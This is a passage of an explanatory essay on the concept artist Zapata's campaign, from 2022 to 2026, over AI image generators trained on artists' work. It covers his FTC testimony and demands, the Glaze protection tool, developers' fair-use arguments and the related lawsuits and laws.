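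Interviews with people in the music business mostly support Zapata's explanation. Water & Music's *Why music AI companies are not flirting with copyright infringement*, based on seven interviews and published in January 2023, puts legal danger first among the reasons these companies avoided unlicensed songs. Its researchers called this fear the "RIAA boogeyman", after the record labels' trade association. They also heard reasons that Zapata leaves out. Many founders were musicians and hated the idea of stealing from other musicians, and a company with its own recordings has something its competitors can't download. Not every developer had avoided training on music, since OpenAI had trained its Jukebox model on 1.2 million songs.

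Stability AI kept up the double standard. In September 2023 it launched a commercial product, Stable Audio, trained on licensed music. It then told US officials that training on existing content was fair use, in a submission quoted by Complete Music Update (2023). If the company believed that, it had no legal need to license the music, so its most likely motive was caution about the music industry. Ed Newton-Rex, who ran its audio team, resigned that November because he disagreed about fair use. Mostaque answered that fair use "supports creative development", according to the BBC's *AI chief quits over 'exploitative' copyright row*.

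Visual artists proved more willing to sue than Zapata had feared. In January 2023, three months after the essay, lawyers filed a class action against Stability AI, Midjourney and the art site DeviantArt. The music industry's lawyers didn't keep AI companies away for good. *Suno Is Now (Legally) Training AI on Licensed Music* (Boisvert, 2026) reports that Suno now trains on licensed music after a settlement with Warner. Nine days later, *Sony Music and UMG say Suno's new models still violates their copyright* (Campbell, 2026) reported that Sony and Universal were suing over Suno's latest models, arguing that the company had found a roundabout way to use unlicensed songs.

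Licensing a work doesn't guarantee that its creator is paid. The American Federation of Musicians claims in a lawsuit that Universal and Warner licensed recordings to two AI companies without paying the musicians who played on them (Law360, *Musicians Say UMG, Warner Stiffed Them On AI Licensing*, June 2026). Concept artists who draw under work-for-hire contracts could also go unpaid if the studio collects the licence fee.

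### The generator he would help to train

At the end of the essay, Zapata describes an image generator he could accept. Its makers would start with public-domain and Creative Commons pictures, add their own, commission more, and pay artists who opted in, perhaps with a royalty whenever someone used their name or work. He says he would probably contribute his own pictures. He has less faith in opt-out schemes such as the one Stability AI was then developing, because artists would have to find and fill in every company's form, often after the model was public.

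AnonVagabond's comment raises a problem with this. It argues that even if courts banned training on copyrighted images, there would be plenty of uncopyrighted ones, and a profitable company could simply hire artists to make more. This is very close to Zapata's own proposal. A company could meet his demand for consent and still build the machine that he expects to put artists out of work. A student's comic would be just as hard to find in the Mega-Feed if every training image were licensed. Zapata thinks a generator built on consent would "leave much art to be made by hard working human beings", but he never explains what would limit such a generator.

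## Speaking for artists in public, from 2022 to 2026

Stan Prokopenko, who founded Proko, and his fellow drawing teacher Vandruff were recording a podcast episode, *Why Be An Artist When There's AI?*, on the day Zapata released his essay on the same subject. They warned listeners that they had recorded it before hearing his argument, which had "instantly made our episode outdated". Prokopenko then interviewed an AI developer, Evan Conrad, and invited Zapata and Karla Ortiz, the concept artist who designed Doctor Strange for Marvel's films, to give the artists' side.

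Prokopenko published that conversation as *AI Ethics, Artists, and What You Can Do About It*. The video lasts more than an hour and a half and has 159,000 views. It is undated, but it has a chapter about DreamUp, the image generator that DeviantArt launched in November 2022, and none about the class action that Ortiz and two other artists filed in January 2023, so the conversation probably took place in the weeks between. Comments marked as four years old in September 2026 fit that date. Much of the talk was practical. It covered data laundering, a meeting with legislators, labour protection and what to do once there was a law, and it ended with unions and guilds.

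In the notes to his essay, Zapata had directed viewers to the Concept Art Association, a US organisation of entertainment artists, for news on organising. On 10 March 2023 he gave the keynote at its AI/ML Media Advocacy Summit, a free online conference. According to the Graphic Artists Guild's *Generative AI Portal*, the other organisers included the guild and societies of illustrators and cartoonists, and there were panels for writers, photographers, musicians and voice actors as well as visual artists. The guild's *Guild Partnering in AI/ML Conference* lists among the speakers Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter whose name had become one of the most popular terms in image-generator prompts. Zapata spoke for 29 minutes, and Timnit Gebru, a well-known AI ethics researcher, later recommended the video on Twitter.

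In May he discussed copyright and the future of work at a Stanford University symposium with Rebecca Blake of the Graphic Artists Guild. He also gave a 17-minute TEDxBerkeley talk, *The problem with AI-generated art*, which appeared online that October. According to the talk's description, his 2022 essay was about "the training practices of text-to-image models". That description is narrow, since he also worried in the essay about the Mega-Feed and the minds of students, but a regulator might be able to change training practices.

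### The FTC roundtable

On 4 October 2023 Zapata spoke for the Concept Art Association at the FTC's online roundtable. The agenda gave twelve speakers about five minutes each, followed by a 20-minute discussion. The speakers included a screenwriter, a novelist, a magazine editor and representatives of actors, musicians and fashion models. None represented an AI company. The FTC wanted to hear from people whom policymakers usually leave out, and technology executives had met senators in private a few weeks earlier. Still, the event consisted of complaints that nobody there was assigned to test.

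The most convenient record is the FTC's *Generative Artificial Intelligence and the Creative Economy Staff Report* (December 2023), published with a "quote book" that includes more than a dozen remarks by Zapata.

He explained that most artists advertise by posting their work on social media and their own websites, where anyone can scrape it, or collect it automatically. An unknown artist who kept their work offline to avoid scraping would have trouble getting hired. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy added that some people may have agreed to AI training in a platform's terms of service, which he joked might take a week to read. Those artists may have legally consented, so their complaint would be about the quality of that consent.

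Zapata's most original point was about employers. His essay had not covered work for hire, but he later told the FTC that an artist could work for Disney for 25 years, and that Disney could then train a model on all of that work and have "a free and tireless replica of you". The replica wouldn't be free, because a model costs money to train and run, but the danger is otherwise real, since a studio can fine-tune a generator on a fairly small collection.

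He gave no example of a studio doing this. Tim Friedlander, president of the National Association of Voice Actors, described a company that dropped a New York voice actor after three years because it had enough recordings to make a synthetic version of the voice. By August 2026, AI had become a public controversy in film concept art too. *The Masters of the Universe AI art controversy* (Foley, 2026) connected a dispute over that film with an earlier one over *Spider-Man: Brand New Day*. Neither dispute shows that a studio has trained a model on its own artists' work.

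Zapata also complained that AI companies often encourage users to ask for pictures in the style of a particular artist, and that many of the results end up online with that artist's name attached. A client who searches for the artist may find pictures the artist didn't make, or a free model that imitates the artist's work. Ortiz said people had used her name in this way thousands of times. US copyright law doesn't protect style, so the artist may have no copyright claim. But a client who mistakes an imitation for the artist's own work has been misled, and the FTC is responsible for policing deception.

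His last main point developed his essay's objection that opt-outs come too late. OpenAI had just announced DALL-E 3, along with a form artists could use to ask the company to leave their pictures out of future training. Zapata called this an inefficient, one-by-one system and noted that OpenAI neither revealed its training data nor let anyone search it. Artists had to guess which pictures to list, and the form did nothing about the current model, from which pictures can't be removed on request. Ortiz said the only way to remove one was to retrain the whole model from scratch. Researchers were working on methods that take less computation, known as machine unlearning, and the FTC's staff listed progress on these methods as a question for further study.

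An opt-out has some value, because companies replace their models often and a request made in 2023 could have kept a picture out of several later ones. But John August of the Writers Guild of America West called having to track down every company "an enormous administrative burden", and Ortiz asked about artists who can't read the language of the form or don't know this is happening.

### What Zapata asked for

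The quote book has his demands scattered under different headings. Put together, they amount to this:

- Companies should train commercial models only on public-domain works or on works whose owners have opted in, even if they have to destroy their current models.
- They should have to disclose their training sets, and artists should have tools to check that they comply.
- They should pay a fine for past practices, plus a fee to all affected artists for each generated image, backdated for as long as the company has been for-profit.
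- Regulators should close "research-to-commercial loopholes", which let a company profit from data gathered under a research exemption.
- Licences should go towards new models built on consent and not towards fine-tuning existing ones.

He wanted regulation to cover work for hire too, but didn't say what it should require. August was more specific, and wanted artists to have a right to consent and payment even when they don't hold the copyright.

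The fee per image is the hardest demand to make sense of. A generated picture draws on the whole training set, so in principle everyone in it is affected. If a company paid ten cents for each of a billion generated pictures, it would pay $100 million. Divided equally among the 160 million training images that Nasr and colleagues counted for Stable Diffusion, that would give an artist with 50 pictures in the set about $30. Zapata had complained at the same event that Shutterstock's fund for contributors paid "actual fractions of a penny" per image. To support anyone, the fee would have to be much larger or go only to artists named in the prompt, and the second option is closer to the royalty he had proposed in his essay.

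### What the FTC could do

The staff wrote that many of the concerns "lay beyond the scope of the Commission's jurisdiction". The FTC can't rewrite copyright law, require payment for every generated image or change who owns work for hire.

However, the FTC's staff wrote that training a model on protected work without consent, or selling output that mimics a creator's style, "may constitute" unfair competition or a deceptive practice, especially if it deceives consumers or reduces the value of the creator's work. They added that a practice could be lawful under other laws and still be unfair competition. The FTC had made a similar argument to the US Copyright Office in October 2023. Marathe (2024), in *How Likely FTC's Comments On Copyright & AI May Become Policy*, described that argument as a way to bring copyright disputes within the agency's reach.

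Even destroying models had a precedent. In 2021 the FTC made Everalbum, a photo-storage company, delete facial-recognition algorithms it had developed from its users' photos. But Everalbum had misled those users about how it used their photos, whereas most artists whose work was in LAION-5B had no dealings with Stability AI.

The staff report was a summary and didn't commit the agency to anything. The three commissioners who spoke at the roundtable also lost their influence over what the agency did next. Lina Khan, the chair, left in early 2025, and President Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya that March.

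### The case for the developers

The developers' main argument is that training is fair use because a model learns general patterns and uses them to make something new. Midjourney made this argument in court after Disney and Universal sued it in 2025. It said its software synthesises a new image from scratch rather than retrieving a stored one. This is usually true, though Nasr and colleagues found exceptions in other models. Midjourney also said dozens of its subscribers used email addresses belonging to the companies suing it, and that visual effects firms working for those companies liked the product too.

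If professionals want image generators, destroying the current ones would hurt some artists as well as the companies. *Art and the science of generative AI* (2023), a white paper by researchers, argues that generative AI is a new medium with its own possibilities and not the end of art.

Developers can defend opt-out in the same way. If training is legal without permission, an opt-out gives artists a choice the law doesn't require. Opt-in would mean finding the owners of hundreds of millions of pictures, many of them anonymous. Companies that already own large archives could manage that most easily, so the rule might leave image generation to stock-photo agencies and film studios. This is awkward for Zapata, who fears that studios will train replicas of their artists.

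A shared opt-out registry would remove some of the burden on artists, since one request could reach every developer. The company Spawning was building one in 2023, but developers didn't have to comply with it. A compulsory registry would be a reasonable compromise for artists who mainly object to making separate requests, but it wouldn't satisfy Zapata, who thinks developers should have to ask first.

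### Glaze

Later in October 2023, Zapata appeared on two panels at LightBox Expo in Pasadena. One was about art and law, with Ortiz, researcher Harry Jiang and Travis Manfredi from the Saveri law firm, which represents the artists in Ortiz's class action. The other was about Glaze, a free program that artists can use without waiting for a court or regulator to act. That panel included Ben Zhao, the University of Chicago computer scientist who leads Glaze's development.

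Glaze tries to stop people from fine-tuning a generator on an artist's pictures to copy their style. It first makes a version of the picture in a very different style, for example a charcoal drawing in the manner of Van Gogh. It then looks for small changes δ to the original picture x that make the following distance as small as possible:

‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x_T)‖²

Here x_T is the version in the other style, and Φ turns a picture into the list of numbers an image model uses to represent it. Glaze also limits how visible δ can be. A person still sees roughly the original drawing, but its list of numbers is close to that of the Van Gogh version. A generator fine-tuned on enough of these pictures should learn the wrong style.

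Shawn Shan, Zhao and colleagues tested Glaze with more than 1,000 artists and reported in 2023 that it disrupted imitation over 92% of the time under normal conditions. But in 2024 Robert Hönig, Javier Rando, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr tested Glaze and similar programs against people determined to copy a style. They concluded that none of the programs reliably protected artists and that using them might give artists a false sense of security. Glaze's developers had warned from the start that it was not a permanent solution.

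The program may still deter someone who isn't trying very hard. It can't protect pictures that companies have already collected, and it does little to address Zapata's fear of replicas, because an artist has to give the studio a clean file.

### The demands in court and in law

US courts have so far given opt-in little support. In June 2025 two federal judges in San Francisco ruled that companies had made fair use of books when they trained language models on them without permission. William Alsup ruled in a case against Anthropic, and Vince Chhabria in one against Meta. The rulings don't bind other judges, and neither case was about pictures.

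Chhabria's reasoning was more encouraging for artists than the result. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing work, but the writers suing Meta had brought too little evidence of this. Zapata had made a similar argument to the FTC, saying a freely downloadable copycat could be "devastating to individual careers". An artist would now have to prove the damage with evidence of lost commissions or falling prices.

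*Andersen v. Stability AI*, the class action that Ortiz helped start, is much closer to Zapata's objection, though he isn't a named plaintiff. Judge William Orrick dismissed most of it in October 2023 but let the artists rewrite it. In August 2024 he allowed their main copyright claims to go ahead against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and the AI company Runway. He found it plausible that Stable Diffusion contains protected works in some form. At that stage he had to assume the artists' factual claims were true, and he didn't decide whether the training was fair use.

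Disney and Universal's suit against Midjourney could do more to change the industry, since the studios can afford a long case and own some of the most recognisable characters in the world. Georgetown Law noted that the court order the studios wanted could shut Midjourney down, at least temporarily. But the studios are suing as the characters' owners, so the concept artists who designed those characters may get nothing if the studios win.

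The Anthropic case produced the closest thing to a retroactive payment. Alsup ruled that training was fair use but that downloading and keeping a library of pirated books wasn't, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of some 500,000 books. The payment was for pirated copies, so the settlement doesn't establish a fee for training or for each thing a model generates. Visual artists would find it harder to make the same piracy argument because most of the pictures in LAION-5B were on public web pages.

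Of Zapata's demands, disclosure has made the most progress. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data, and it set August 2026 as the date when the European Commission could start enforcing this. Developers have to name the largest websites they scraped, so an artist might learn that a company used a portfolio site, but not whether it used a particular drawing. The Act also requires developers to respect opt-outs, an approach that Zapata called "completely insufficient".

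California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, also requires only a general summary of the training data, including whether it contains copyrighted work. LAION-5B met Zapata's demand for a public, searchable list better than these laws do. The Graphic Artists Guild has endorsed a stronger California bill, AB 412, which would let copyright owners ask a developer whether it had used their work and sue if the developer didn't answer properly.

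German courts have taken the opposite view to Zapata's on research exemptions. The photographer Robert Kneschke sued LAION for downloading one of his pictures while building its dataset. A Hamburg court ruled in 2024 that the copying was legal as scientific research, even though companies could later use the dataset, and an appeal court upheld the result in December 2025.

Licensing has grown without the limits Zapata wanted. In December 2025 Disney announced that it would license more than 200 characters to OpenAI for its existing video generator, Sora. The deal fell through, and Cherlow and Shraga (2026), in *From Template to Cautionary Tale*, treated it as a warning for other Hollywood companies.

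### How prominent he became

Zapata was influential among illustrators but much less visible outside their field. In *Ep. 235* of a podcast for artists, Thorp introduced him through the essay and its effect on the art community. But VentureBeat's report on the FTC roundtable did not mention him, and the FTC's own blog post about the staff report quoted Ortiz, Friedlander and the novelist Douglas Preston. Ortiz was the better-known advocate. She was a plaintiff in a lawsuit, had worked on Marvel films and appeared before a Senate subcommittee in July 2023.

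Many other artists shared his main concerns. AIhub's *Understanding artists' perspectives on generative AI art and transparency, ownership, and fairness* (2025) describes a survey of 459 artists, most of whom wanted developers to disclose the art they train on. The artists also saw uses for the technology, so most of them may not have shared his whole view of it.

Few statements by Zapata about AI from 2024 to 2026 are easy to find. He may have said more in livestreams, which rarely leave a written record. In the *Muddy Colors* conversation, the host placed him and Ortiz "at the tip of the spear" of the AI debate, but Zapata didn't discuss it. He came closest at the end, when the host invited him to promote a fellow artist. He chose the members of The Animation Guild, who were then negotiating with the big studios, and said artists were going to need more organised labour. He had told the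 FTC that visual artists lacked strong unions. At the same event, August credited the screenwriters' new AI protections to a strike of nearly five months.
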